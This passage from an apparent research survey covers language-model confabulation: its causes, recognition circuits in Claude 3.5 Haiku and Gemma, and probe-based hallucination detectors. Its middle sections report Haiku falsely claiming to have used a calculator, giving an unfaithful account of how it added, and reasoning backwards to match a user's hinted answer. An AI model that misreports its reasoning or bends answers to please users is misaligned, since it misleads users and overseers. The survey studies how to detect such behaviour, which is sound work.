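| Error learned from false data | 2% | 97% | 1% | G12D |
| Lie | 2% | 97% | 1% | G12D |

The confabulation and the lucky guess come from the same state of the model and differ only in the randomly chosen letter. No detector that reads the activations before that choice could tell them apart. Reading the activations afterwards would not help much, because the model has nothing to check the letter against. The definition at the start of this section depends on whether an answer has a basis, not on whether it is true, so the lucky guess is a confabulation too. Farquhar et al. and Kazei count only wrong answers as confabulations.

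This limits how well any detector of guessing can predict errors. Suppose a model answers 100 questions. It knows the answers to 50 and guesses the rest, getting 20 of those right. A perfect detector of guessing flags all 50 guesses, but its AUROC for telling the 30 wrong answers from the 70 right ones is only 0.86, because it gives the lucky guesses the same score as the wrong ones.

In the slip, the model gives the right letter a high probability, but the software happens to pick an unlikely one. A detector could catch this by comparing the written letter with the most probable one, and asking again would nearly always produce G12C. A slip is harder to catch if an odd wording makes G12D the most probable answer. The detector would then have to find that the activations still carry the right answer, or that the model gives it when the question is worded differently.

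It can be hard to tell whether a model knows something. Kazei wrote 153 questions about obscure facts that were probably in the training data, and Qwen3-1.7B failed on about two-thirds of them. Some of these failures may be slips, but many are probably ignorance, because a model doesn't learn everything in its training data.

Some errors are neither slips nor gaps in factual knowledge. Kalai and colleagues report that DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials when asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK". These answers are wrong and arbitrary, so they meet the narrow definition of confabulation, even though the word was in the prompt. The model receives the word as tokens such as "D" and "EEP", not as single letters, and seems to lack a reliable way to count them. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning, spells the word and counts correctly. A detector that looks for a missing fact might miss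 this kind of error.

When a model learns an error from false training data, its answer has a basis, but a false one. A detector might have something to detect if the training text also contained corrections and the model represented both versions. If every source gave G12D, the model would store the false claim the same way it stores a true one, and the two would differ only in whether they match the facts.

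The lie and the learned error have the same output probabilities, so a detector would have to examine earlier steps in the computation. To identify a lie, it would have to show that the activations represent G12C as the answer and that something else, such as an instruction to deceive, makes the model write G12D. Finding G12C in the activations would not be enough, since a model may represent several candidates while computing its answer. Removing the instruction is a better test, because a model that was lying should then answer G12C, while one that had learned the error should still answer G12D.

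### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

A model can also confabulate about itself by giving a false account of how it reached an answer, even when the answer is correct. In the best-known example, Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for 36 + 59 and built an attribution graph for its answer of 95.

The graph contains two parallel paths. One estimates the sum. In it, a feature for adding something near 57 feeds a feature for adding something near 36 to something near 60, which feeds a feature for sums near 92. The other path computes the last digit exactly. Features for numbers ending in 6 and in 9 lead to a feature that acts like one entry in a memorized addition table, which leads to a feature for sums ending in 5. Together, the two results determine the answer, because 95 is the only number ending in 5 that is within 5 of 92. The tens digit comes from the estimate, so neither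 path needs to carry a digit.

When the researchers asked Haiku how it got the answer, it described the method children learn at school: adding the ones to get 15, "carrying the 1", and then adding the tens. The researchers also built a graph for the 95 in this longer conversation and found the same features as before.

The addition-table feature was also active in a different setting, citations of the journal *Polymer*. A volume's year is 1959 plus its number, so volume 36 appeared in 1995. Replacing the feature for 6 + 9 with one for 9 + 9 changed the model's predicted year from 1995 to 1998. This is good evidence that such features can set the last digit, although it comes from a citation rather than the sum itself. The graph could still be missing a carrying step, but the two paths can produce 95 without one.

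Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to how the model learned each skill. It learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, most of which people wrote. It learned to add through whatever weight adjustments improved its predictions, so its explanation need not match its method.

The narrow definition of confabulation probably misses this case. Haiku's account is false only as a description of what the model did. The arithmetic in it is all correct, so a fact-checker would find no error. The account is also unlikely to vary much between samples, because the school method is by far the most common way to explain such a sum.

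### An honest calculation, an invented one and a hint

The same study compared three pieces of written reasoning on harder calculations. In one, Haiku had to find the square root of 0.64. The graph showed it computing the square root of 64, a step that a truthful account of the calculation would include.

In another, it needed the cosine of 23423, which it can't compute directly. It wrote that it had used a calculator, although it had no access to one. The graph showed no sign of a calculation, and Lindsey and colleagues concluded that the model was guessing. They call this "bullshitting", in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense of speaking without regard for the truth. They add that the graph might be incomplete. For example, the model might favour some digits because cosines of random angles are most often close to 1 or −1.

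In the last example, the user asked for help with the same cosine but claimed to have worked out by hand that the final answer was 4. The next step in the problem was to multiply the cosine by 5. The graph showed that the model worked backwards, using features for the 4 in the hint and for dividing by 5 to get 0.8, which it then presented as the cosine. This is close to the true value, which is about 0.755 for an angle in radians. When the researchers suppressed the features for 4, for 5 or for dividing by 5, the model moved away from 0.8.

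The researchers also changed the number in the hint. On the cosine problem, the model's reasoning consistently arrived at whatever answer the user suggested. When the square-root problem included a hint, the model always found that the square root of 64 is 8, despite some second-guessing. This test doesn't require seeing inside the model, and it is strong evidence that the hint determined the answer to the cosine problem but not to the square-root problem. The graph also shows how the model used the hint but, like other attribution graphs, can't show why the model attended to it. The researchers chose these prompts with a clear idea of what they would find, which makes the task much easier than auditing a model for unknown faults.

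Probes may be able to find such cases with fewer resources. Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) gave several families of models multiple-choice questions with a hint towards one option. Their probes could identify reasoning that rationalized the hinted answer even when the text didn't make this obvious, and some worked before the model had written any reasoning. *Decoding Answers Before Chain-of-Thought* (Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) found more generally that models trained to follow instructions often settle on an answer before they write their reasoning. The reasoning may then justify the answer rather than show how the model reached it.

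But an incomplete account is not necessarily false. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, criticize a common test that labels written reasoning unfaithful whenever it omits a hint that affected the answer. They argue that any short text must omit much of what a model computes. In some of the models they tested, more than half of the flagged reasoning was faithful by other measures. The claim about the calculator is still false, because it describes a step that never took place.

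### Why training rewards confident guesses

Kalai and colleagues trace invented facts to both main stages of training. In the first, pretraining, a model learns to predict text. Text that begins "Adam Kalai was born on" almost always continues with a date, so a model that has never seen the right date still learns to supply one. A model can learn spelling patterns from other words, but no pattern connects a person's name to a birthday.

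They show that, in a simplified setting, the rate of such errors should be at least roughly the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training data. If 20 percent of birthdays appear once, the model should get at least about 20 percent of birthdays wrong. The reasoning goes back to Alan Turing. If 20 percent of the birthdays in a large sample belong to people it mentions only once, then about 20 percent of the next birthdays drawn from the same source will belong to people it doesn't mention at all.

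This holds even if the training data contains no errors, but only for models whose probabilities match how often they are right. Confabulation is still avoidable, because a program that looked up answers in a database and otherwise replied "I don't know" would never invent a birthday.

Later training could teach a model to do the same, but the usual tests discourage it. Most give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A random birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of being right, so on such a test it is worth slightly more than admitting ignorance. Of ten popular tests that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". They propose taking away $t/(1-t)$ points for each error and telling the model so. If the model's chance of being right is $p$, its expected score for answering is then

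$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t},$$

which is above zero only when $p$ is greater than $t$. With $t = 0.75$, an error costs three points, and a model should answer only if it is more than 75 percent sure.

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the incentive with the published scores of two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a test of factual knowledge. The older o4-mini answered almost every question and got more than three-quarters wrong. GPT-5-mini declined to answer far more often and made far fewer errors, yet o4-mini had slightly higher accuracy. When the questions included the scoring rules, GPT-5-mini became the more accurate of the two.

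The arithmetic shows that these tests reward guessing. The evidence that models still guess for this reason is less direct, because it depends on how much developers use such scores to guide training. Falsehoods in the training data are a separate cause of false answers, and better scoring would do little for a model that is confident a myth is true.

### Which errors should leave a trace

A guess should leave some trace inside the model. When a model spreads its probability over many possible birthdays, something in its activations must produce that spread, and a detector may be able to find it even if the answer sounds confident. The trace need not be a feature that represents confabulation. Kazei looked for such a feature in Qwen3-1.7B with a sparse autoencoder and didn't find one. Kazei suggests that the model confabulates by running its ordinary answering process without the fact. Since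 sparse autoencoders miss many concepts, one failed search in a very small model doesn't show that models lack such a feature. Slips and lies should also leave traces if the right answer is present in the activations while the model writes another.

Semantic entropy measures how much the meaning of a model's answers varies, so it should not detect a falsehood that the model gives as consistently as a truth. Farquhar acknowledged this limit in the University of Oxford's 2024 announcement of the work. He said that the most dangerous failures occur when a system does something bad but is "confident and systematic".

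False accounts of reasoning need a different kind of detector. Haiku might show no sign of doubt when it claims to have carried the 1, because the school method is a correct and very familiar explanation of how to add. To show that the claim is false, a researcher has to find out how the model added the numbers and compare that with its account. The answer based on a hint is easier to expose, because the activations should show that the model used the hint.

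## Why a model answers when it does not know

Training rewards guessing, but that doesn't explain why a model guesses on some questions and declines others. When asked which sport an invented athlete plays, Claude 3.5 Haiku replies that it can't find a record of him. When asked for a paper by a well-known AI researcher, it names one he didn't write. The best-supported explanation is that declining depends on whether the model recognizes the name, which it can do without knowing the answer.

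### Latents for known and unknown names

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2025), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for signs of recognition in Google's Gemma 2 models, using existing sparse autoencoders for every layer. They first had the models complete sentences about basketball players, films, cities and songs, such as "The movie 12 Angry Men was directed by". A name counted as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. They discarded the rest.

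They then recorded which latents were active on the last token of each name. A latent's score for known names was

$$s = f_{\text{known}} - f_{\text{unknown}},$$

where each $f$ is the share of names in that group on which the latent is active. A latent active on 80 percent of known players and 5 percent of unknown ones, for example, would score 0.75. For unknown names, they reversed the subtraction. They wanted latents for recognition in general, not just for basketball, so they ranked each latent by its lowest score across the four types of name.

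The latents that best separated familiar names from altered or unfamiliar ones were in the middle layers, from about layer 9 of 26 in the 2-billion-parameter model. One was active on real names such as "Yellow Submarine", and another on altered or unfamiliar names such as "Michael Joordan", "20 Angry Men" and "Turquoise Submarine".

The researchers found these latents in the base model, which has only learned to predict text. They tested the latents' effect in the chat model, which Google had trained further to act as an assistant and to decline some questions it can't answer. Adding the unknown-name direction made the smaller chat model decline almost every question, including where the basketball star LeBron James was born. Adding the known-name direction reduced refusals only slightly, but it could make the model invent answers. For example, the model normally declined to say when a made-up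 player called Wilson Brown was born, but with this direction added it gave his birthday as 1 August 1994.

These steering vectors were about twice as long as the activations they were added to, far outside the normal range. A better test removed the unknown-name direction from every weight matrix that writes to the residual stream. Refusals fell sharply, so this direction seems to affect whether the chat model declines to answer. Ferrando and colleagues suggest that chat training repurposed an existing recognition mechanism. The effects were weaker in the 9-billion-parameter model and in Llama 3.1 8B.

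Recognition also affects how the model looks up facts. Some attention heads in later layers copy attributes, such as a film's director, from the name to the end of the prompt. These heads attend more to known names than unknown ones. Adding the unknown-name direction reduced their attention to the name, even when it was famous, and adding the known-name direction increased it. In the Wilson Brown example, the heads presumably attended more to the name even though there was no birthday to copy from it.

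### Declining by default in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Anthropic researchers found a related circuit in Claude 3.5 Haiku, using the same kind of attribution graph as for the Dallas question. They gave the model a name it doesn't know, Michael Batkin, and asked which sport he plays. Features related to sport pushed it towards naming one, but a group of "can't answer" features outweighed them, and the model apologized.

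The "can't answer" features are on by default in a conversation because they receive input from features that are active whenever a user is talking to an assistant. Features for unfamiliar names strengthen them, and these name features also seem to be on by default whenever a name appears. When the researchers gave Haiku the unfinished sentence "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" as plain text rather than as part of a conversation, it continued with "pickleball".

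For Michael Jordan, the graph showed features for known names and known answers suppressing the "can't answer" features, and the model replied "Basketball". When the researchers activated the known-name and known-answer features on the Batkin question, Haiku named an apparently random sport, in one case chess. When they suppressed the same features on the Jordan question, Haiku sometimes gave a doubtful reply such as "Hypothetical".

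Other interventions fit this explanation less well. Activating the unfamiliar-name features was not enough to make Haiku decline the question about Jordan, and most of the effects required activations far above those on the original prompts. The researchers concluded that they had found only part of the mechanism.

### When the name is familiar but the fact is missing

The same researchers asked Haiku to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher. It answered with "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper in his field that he didn't write. But when they asked for a paper by Josh Batson, a member of their team, it said it couldn't confidently name one.

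The known-name and known-answer features were inactive for Batson. Several were active for Karpathy, though more weakly than for Jordan. When the researchers strongly suppressed these features, the "can't answer" features became more active and Haiku eventually declined to answer. When they activated the known-name and known-answer features on the Batson question, Haiku invented an answer.

To illustrate how this could happen with invented numbers, suppose the "can't answer" features start at 4, familiarity with the name subtracts from that, and the model declines if the result is above 2. Batkin's name subtracts nothing, so the model declines. Jordan's subtracts 4 and Karpathy's subtracts 2.5, so the model answers both questions. The calculation doesn't include whether the model can name a paper by Karpathy.

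This suggests the hypothesis that a model confabulates when it recognizes the name in a question but lacks the particular fact. The Karpathy experiment is good evidence that this can happen, but it is a single case that the researchers chose.

### Recognition without reliable facts

The hypothesis matters in practice only if models often recognize names without knowing much about them. Brzezinka (2026), in *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*, tested this on four sizes of Bielik, a family of Polish language models. Brzezinka asked the models who someone was, using 42 names of famous athletes, 42 of obscure athletes and 42 invented names. A probe read the activations at the end of each question, before the model wrote anything. A language model then judged five answers about each famous athlete, once by a strict standard and once by a more lenient one.

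| Model size (parameters) | Probe, famous or invented (AUROC) | All five answers right, strict | All five answers right, lenient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 0.991 | 0 of 42 | 6 of 42 |
| 4.5 billion | 1.000 | 2 of 42 | 16 of 42 |
| 7 billion | 0.990 | 10 of 42 | 24 of 42 |
| 11 billion | 0.997 | 19 of 42 | 33 of 42 |

Even the smallest model distinguished famous names from invented ones almost perfectly, but it made mistakes in describing almost all of the athletes. A typical mistake was crediting the footballer Robert Lewandowski with a world championship he never won. The strict judge also failed some answers only because they were cut off at 64 tokens, so the lenient figures are probably fairer.

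However, the Bielik models also confabulated about unfamiliar names. In 2,520 answers about athletes, two-thirds of which were about obscure or invented people, they declined twice and hedged once. Familiarity can lead to confabulation by suppressing a model's tendency to decline, but these models hardly have that tendency. The hypothesis therefore applies only to models that have learned to decline.

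Many models do not decline to answer when asked about an unfamiliar name. Brzezinka (2026), in *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models*, compared the largest models from four families. Probes could tell real names from invented ones in all four models, but only Google's Gemma-4-12B ever declined to answer. The other three never did in 1,600 answers each. *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026) reports a similar split. Some models often admit that they don't recognize a name, while others, which it calls "fluent hallucinators", always supply a biography.

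In Gemma-4-12B, familiarity had a large effect on refusals. Pushing activations towards "unfamiliar" raised the refusal rate for famous athletes from 24 to 100 percent. Pushing them towards "familiar" lowered the rate for obscure and invented athletes from 73 percent to zero, and the model wrote fluent biographies instead. Random directions of the same length never made the model refuse and often made its output nonsensical. Brzezinka built the familiarity direction from the same athletes used in the test and added it at every token, so the effect may be smaller in other settings.

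Factors other than familiarity also affect whether Gemma-4-12B declines to answer. It declined 52 to 64 percent of the time when asked about real people, depending on their profession, but only 3 percent of the time when asked about cities. Brzezinka attributes this to a policy of caution about biographies. A separate direction in a later layer, nearly perpendicular to the familiarity direction, could also suppress refusals.

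### Is familiarity self-knowledge?

Ferrando and colleagues suggest that the recognition latents might be a form of self-knowledge, because they indicate whether the model can recall facts about a name. However, a model may know where someone was born but not when. A latent that responds only to the name activates equally for both questions, so it doesn't indicate which one the model can answer.

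Familiarity is still useful evidence. In Bielik-11B and Qwen3-14B, it helped predict wrong answers even after Brzezinka accounted for how often people viewed the subject's Wikipedia page. A person might rely on recognizing a name in roughly the same way, and be misled in the same way.

A signal of whether a particular answer is right would be closer to self-knowledge, but the evidence for one is weaker. Ferrando and colleagues looked for latents that differed between right and wrong answers in chat models, excluding questions the models declined to answer. The best latent in Gemma 2B had an AUROC of 0.732. In ordinary text, it is active on phrases about undisclosed information, such as a fire whose cause "remains under investigation". In tests of Bielik on famous athletes, probes for wrong answers gave inconsistent results. The best reached 0.929 in the 11-billion-parameter model, but the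 group it had to detect contained only nine athletes.

The models were also poor at reporting what they recognized. Ferrando and colleagues asked Gemma 2 whether it was sure it knew a given player, film, city or song. The model leaned towards "Yes" even for unknown names, and steering with the recognition latents changed this only slightly.

### Errors that come from a strong association

A model can also be wrong about a famous person because it has learned too strong a connection, not because it has nothing to draw on. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, give the example of a model that says Barack Obama was born in Chicago. His name and the city often appear together in training text, so the model may produce "Chicago" in much the same way as it would recall a true fact. (Their example of a correct answer from the same association, that Obama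 studied in Chicago, is itself wrong. He taught there.)

They separated such errors from plain guesses by blocking attention to the subject's name and measuring how much the model's predictions changed. An error counted as associated with the name if the predictions changed more than they did on average for correct answers. Llama-3-8B made 8,787 errors, and 16 percent of them were associated. For the subjects with the most Wikipedia views, 14 percent of all answers were associated errors and 34 percent were other errors. The cutoff is somewhat arbitrary, since some correct answers also fall below it. But most errors about popular subjects seem closer to guesses than to mistaken recall, as the familiar-name hypothesis would predict.

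The difference matters when training a model to decline questions it would get wrong. The researchers trained Llama to decline 1,000 questions on which it had made unassociated errors, and to keep its answers to 1,000 it had got right. On new questions, it declined 82 percent of those that had led to unassociated errors, but only 28 percent of those that had led to associated errors, about the same as the 29.5 percent it declined among questions it had previously answered correctly. When trained on associated errors instead, it declined only 33 percent of new questions that had led to such errors.

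A 2026 replication in the base version of Gemma 2 2B found what may be an error of this kind in Arabic. When prompted in Arabic for the city where the Eiffel Tower stands, the model gave Dubai the highest probability, at 32 percent. In English, its most likely answer was Paris. The Arabic word for tower, *burj*, also begins the name of Dubai's Burj Khalifa, which might explain the mistake. The experimenter then took features that were active for the Eiffel Tower but not for an invented tower, and added them at double strength to the Arabic prompt about the invented tower. This raised the probability of Dubai from 2.8 to 7.5 percent, so these features can promote wrong answers as well as right ones.

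The replication gives less support for a general recognition mechanism. Adding 4,697 features from a prompt about Michael Jordan to one about Michael Batkin made "basketball" the top prediction, at 12.5 percent. But those features presumably include ones for basketball, so the result need not involve recognition. Removing all 4,697 from the Jordan prompt did about as much damage as removing the same number of random features. The experimenter also found 106 features that were active for Jordan, Obama and Einstein but for none of the invented people, and removing these had almost no effect. Base models are not trained to decline questions, so this doesn't contradict the circuit in Haiku, but the experimenter did not find the compact set of recognition features.

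### Citations, dates, numbers and long reasoning

The hypothesis fits false citations best, at least when the question names a familiar author. It could also explain many invented dates. The three birthdays DeepSeek-V3 gave for Adam Kalai fit the hypothesis if the model recognized his name, but nobody has checked whether it did. A model that seldom declines to answer might also have invented a date for a name it did not recognize.

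Many numerical errors, such as Haiku's guess at the cosine of 23423 and DeepSeek-V3's miscount of the letters in "DEEPSEEK", involve no name to recognize. Different mechanisms may cause these errors. *HalluSAE* (2026) links individual SAE latents to particular kinds of error, including shifted numbers, a fixed value that the model keeps returning to, and confusion between two entities. If those labels are accurate, a single "unknown" latent would miss many numerical errors.

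Long reasoning is also difficult because the gap in knowledge may not be apparent at the start. A question might ask where the director of a famous film was born, and the model's lack of information about the director may show up only at the second step. *Dr. No* (2026) used SAE latents to make vision-language models decline unanswerable questions. The latents worked best when the prompt itself contained a contradiction. They did not transfer well to MuSiQue, a set of questions that require several facts in sequence. The paper suggests looking for latents at each step of the reasoning instead.

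### Representing a question as unanswerable and answering anyway

Nobody can know the answers to some questions, such as what will happen in the distant future. A model might answer them anyway because it doesn't represent them as unanswerable, or because it does, but the representation has too little influence on what it writes.

An independent 2026 experiment on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct points to the latter. It used 3,369 questions, about a third of them unanswerable. A probe at layer 15 told the two kinds apart with 97.4 percent accuracy, averaged over both kinds. But the model declined only 24.4 percent of the unanswerable questions and 27 percent of the answerable ones, so its refusals bore almost no relation to whether a question had an answer. On average, the unanswerable questions it answered looked slightly more unanswerable than the ones it declined.

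Part of this gap may exist because the probe detected the style of the questions. The answerable ones came from trivia tests, while the unanswerable ones were often subjective or hypothetical. It is also reasonable for Llama to decline a question that has an answer if it doesn't know that answer. The experimenter acknowledges that a probe's success doesn't mean the model uses the information.

*The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) investigates which components influence whether a model answers or abstains. It defines a margin from the model's scores for its first token, which is the highest score of any token that would begin an answer minus the highest score of any token that would begin a reply such as "I don't know". On one unanswerable question, Qwen 3.5 4B had a margin of +3.25, so it answered. Across ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, the sign of the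 margin matched what the model did 97.6 percent of the time. On average, the margin was positive for 27 percent of unanswerable questions.

The margin is a sum of contributions from attention heads and feed-forward layers. The researchers searched for the components that mattered most to it and found a median of 5 percent were enough. The components they classed as promoting an answer tended to come earlier than those they classed as promoting a refusal, which were often too weak to reverse the decision. In this account the model first leans towards answering, whereas Haiku's "can't answer" features are on from the start. Both accounts could be right, since the models differ and a question that nobody can answer differs from one about an unfamiliar name.

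Nguyen and colleagues removed the components they had classified as promoting an answer, which should have made models decline more often. Instead, 31.7 percent of decisions flipped from declining to answering, and only 3.4 percent flipped the other way. Their method of classification may partly explain this. A component counts as promoting an answer if it favours answering more on answerable questions than on unanswerable ones, and it can do that while pushing towards refusal overall. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that these components help the model distinguish the two kinds of question, which seems a better description than promoting answers.

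Strengthening the refusal components up to threefold reduced answers to unanswerable questions from 29.6 to 19.7 percent but raised needless refusals from 32 to 41.5 percent. The models became more cautious without becoming much better at distinguishing when to decline. A small classifier that used each component's separate contribution cut needless refusals to 12.7 percent and chose correctly whether to answer 12.2 percentage points more often than the models did. The components therefore carry information that is lost when the model adds their contributions. *TRAPSBench* (2026) also places the bottleneck near the output, in models that process images and text. Steering a single late layer in one of these models, a Qwen model, raised its rate of declining from 11 to 60 percent on one set of questions.

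Nguyen and colleagues repeated the procedure on Gemma 3 27B and Qwen 3.5 35B. On two new sets of questions, the classifier made the right choice 6.3 percentage points more often than the models did. So models of this size also contain the useful information, but the gain alone doesn't show that they answer for the same reason as the smaller models.

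## Detecting confabulation from internal signals

A detector could use information like that which Nguyen and colleagues found in models' activations to warn people that an answer is probably a guess. The case for building one has five premises:

1. A model's activations differ when it lacks the fact it needs.
2. A simple classifier can read the difference.
3. The classifier responds to the model's state and not to the wording of the question.
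4. The classifier still works on new topics and new models.
5. It is accurate enough to be useful when most of what a model writes is true.

An internal detector should also work better or use less compute than methods that use only the model's output. The best known of these is semantic entropy.

### Asking the same question several times

A model that knows an answer should give it every time, while one that is guessing may give a different answer each time. Farquhar and colleagues at OATML turned this idea into a measurement. The model answers a question several times with random sampling, and a language model groups the answers by meaning. Two answers belong in the same group if each implies the other, given the question. If $P(c)$ is the probability that an answer falls in group $c$, the semantic entropy is

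$$SE = -\sum_c P(c)\,\ln P(c).$$

A simple version uses the share of sampled answers in each group as $P(c)$, so it needs nothing but the text.

In an invented example, a model answers the question about sotorasib's target five times: "KRAS G12C", "It targets KRAS G12C", "The G12C mutant of KRAS", "KRAS G12D" and "KRAS G12V". The first three mean the same thing, so the shares are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, and

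$$SE = -(0.6\ln 0.6 + 0.2\ln 0.2 + 0.2\ln 0.2) \approx 0.95.$$

Five answers with the same meaning would give an entropy of 0, and five with different meanings would give 1.61. Grouping by meaning matters because the five answers here are all worded differently, so an entropy based on exact wording would be 1.61 even if they had all named G12C.

Semantic entropy, computed from ten samples per question, predicted wrong answers with an average AUROC of 0.790 across 30 combinations of model and question set. Entropy computed without regard to meaning reached 0.691, and a classifier trained on the model's final hidden state, an early version of the internal detectors discussed below, reached 0.687.

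The method can group answers incorrectly. Asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, a model answered "1998" once and "1 October 1998" twice, and the method treated these as different answers. The tests also counted consistent errors, which semantic entropy can't detect, so the score of 0.790 probably understates how well it detects arbitrary errors.

The main drawback of semantic entropy is the computation needed to generate ten extra answers. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) presents a way to estimate it that needs 41 percent fewer samples on average for the same performance. A probe still takes far less computation. In *Weakly Supervised Distillation of Hallucination Signals into Transformer Representations*, Salehmohamed, Thakkar and colleagues (2026) timed five probes on Llama-2-7B. Each took less than 7 milliseconds per answer, whereas generating the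 answer took more than 4 seconds.

### Does a missing fact change the activations?

The latents for known and unknown names suggest that it does, at least when the name itself is unfamiliar. In *Semantic Entropy Probes*, Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024) looked for a more general sign. They had models answer each question once and saved the activations. They then sampled ten more answers, calculated their semantic entropy, and trained a linear probe to predict from the saved activations whether that entropy was high or low. Training the probe doesn't require knowing the correct answers, because the labels come from the inconsistency of the model's own answers.

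The probes predicted high semantic entropy with an AUROC between 0.7 and 0.95, depending on the model and questions. They did nearly as well on activations taken before the model wrote anything. So a model's activations often carry information about how much its answers will vary.

To test whether the probe was tracking a lack of information, the researchers supplied the missing facts. Llama-2-7B answered 26 percent of TriviaQA's trivia questions correctly. When each prompt included a passage containing the answer, it answered 78 percent correctly, and its average semantic entropy fell from 1.84 to 0.50. The probe's estimates fell too, although its training data included no prompts with passages. This is good evidence for the first premise. A control with irrelevant passages would make it stronger, since adding any passage changes the activations in ways unrelated to the missing fact.

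The premise doesn't cover errors learned from false data, because in those cases nothing is missing.

### What simple classifiers can read

In a long answer, true and invented details often appear in the same sentence, so a single score for the whole answer is of little use. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, built probes that score each token as the model writes it. To get training labels, they had Claude search the web for every name, date and citation in thousands of long answers. A detail's score is the highest score of any of its tokens, because the error may lie in only one of them, such as the last two digits in "born in 2002".

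On long answers from Llama-3.3-70B, a linear probe distinguished invented details from supported ones with an AUROC of 0.867, compared with 0.714 for a version of semantic entropy adapted to long text. Training small LoRA adapters along with the probe raised its AUROC to 0.905 but slightly changed the model.

This reverses the earlier result, in which semantic entropy beat a classifier on hidden states. The amount of training data may be part of the reason. Farquhar and colleagues used 400 training examples from each question set, while Obeso and colleagues used about 25,000 samples. Semantic entropy is also harder to apply to long answers, because it requires splitting the text into claims and turning each claim into a question. On short trivia questions, the probe's advantage was less consistent. For Llama-3.1-8B, next-token entropy scored 0.938 and the linear probe 0.918.

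Claude's labels are a weak point. A human checker agreed with Claude on 84 percent of 50 details. In passages with planted errors, Claude found 81 percent of the errors but also flagged 16 percent of the unchanged details. The researchers counted a detail as invented if Claude couldn't find enough information about it, so the probe may have learned partly to recognize obscure details, whether or not they were true.

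*HalluSAE* uses sparse autoencoder latents instead of raw activations. It first finds the layers of Gemma-2-9B where activations for false answers move away from those for true ones. It then selects the 100 latents from these layers that most favour the wrong answer's token over the right one's, and trains a linear classifier on them. On HaluEval, a benchmark of true and false answers, the classifier reached an AUROC of 0.929, compared with 0.844 for HaloScope, the best existing detector tested. Randomly chosen latents from the same layers reached 0.76, so the selection helped. But the test set had only 360 examples, and the paper gives two accuracies, 82.8 and 85.6 percent, for what appears to be the same detector.

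### The search for hallucination neurons

A more ambitious claim is that a few neurons are responsible for hallucinations. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) reported in *H-Neurons* that fewer than 0.1 percent of a model's neurons can reliably predict hallucinations. Interventions on these neurons also affected "over-compliance", a model's tendency to go along with requests when it shouldn't. If the claim were right, an engineer might be able to monitor these neurons and turn them down when necessary.

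In *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (September 2026), Cavus, Sabu and colleagues tested this on Gemma 3 4B and a medical version of it. They measured how much each of 348,160 neurons contributed to its layer's output. They then fitted a regression with a penalty that sets most weights to zero and kept the neurons with nonzero weights. On TriviaQA, nine neurons predicted Gemma's wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.811.

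The detection result held up, but on an easier task than a real detector would face. The researchers sampled ten answers to each question and kept only the questions where all ten were right or all ten were wrong. This excluded questions that the model sometimes gets right and sometimes gets wrong, like the one about sotorasib.

The regression could have selected other neurons instead. If two neurons always rise and fall together, it needs only one of them, and small changes in the data can determine which. Of 22 neurons selected across three question sets, 19 had a correlation above 0.7 with a neuron that was not selected. When the researchers resampled the data and repeated the selection, two selections shared, on average, only 45 to 69 percent of the neurons that appeared in either. No neuron was selected for all three question sets.

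The interventions were even less convincing. Suppressing the nine neurons lowered Gemma's accuracy from 49.6 to 47.2 percent, while suppressing random neurons in the same layers lowered it to 48.2 percent. Cavus and colleagues take this as support for a causal role because the first drop was statistically significant. But if these neurons caused false answers, suppressing them should have made the model more accurate. Doubling their activations also made it slightly less accurate, so the experiment may show only that disturbing the model lowers its accuracy.

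Vankadaru, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Readable but Not Controllable*, reached a similar conclusion in July about medical questions. They tested three medical models and one general one, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Probes on a single layer predicted wrong answers with AUROCs from 0.77 to 0.86. But probes using 500 neurons chosen at random from that layer came within 0.007 of the best selection. Choosing particular neurons helped noticeably only when the probe could use fewer than about 50.

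They then tried to reduce errors by changing the activations of the most predictive neurons, and by steering along directions that separated right from wrong answers. None of the 16 combinations of model and dataset showed a significant effect compared with controls. Some of these tests were weak because they included fewer than 50 wrong answers. They also changed only one layer at a time, so broader interventions might still work. Still, the result fits the earlier evidence that a probe can read information the model hardly uses.

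The table compares the main detectors on data similar to their training data. The AUROCs in different rows come from different tasks, so only comparisons within a row are fair.

| Detector | Model | Data | AUROC | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe (Obeso and colleagues) | Llama-3.3-70B | Details in long answers | 0.867 | Semantic entropy, 0.714 |
| 100 SAE latents (*HalluSAE*) | Gemma-2-9B | HaluEval | 0.929 | HaloScope, 0.844 |
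| 9 neurons (Cavus and colleagues) | Gemma 3 4B | TriviaQA, consistent cases only | 0.811 | Guessing, 0.5 |
| Selected neurons (Vankadaru and colleagues) | Llama-3.1-8B | Medical questions | 0.863 | 500 random neurons, 0.859 |

Kossen and colleagues found that semantic entropy probes did about as well on familiar data as probes trained on correct answers. Together, these results support the second premise. They show that a linear classifier can usually separate right answers from wrong ones much better than chance, but they don't show what the classifier uses to separate them.

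### Reading the model or reading the question

The right baseline for a probe that predicts a model's errors from its activations is a classifier that sees only the question. Some questions are harder than others, and a classifier can often identify them from the wording alone. Because activations encode the prompt, a probe could use the same wording to predict errors well without detecting anything about what information the model has stored. Comparing a trained network with a random one would not show whether the activations add anything to the text.

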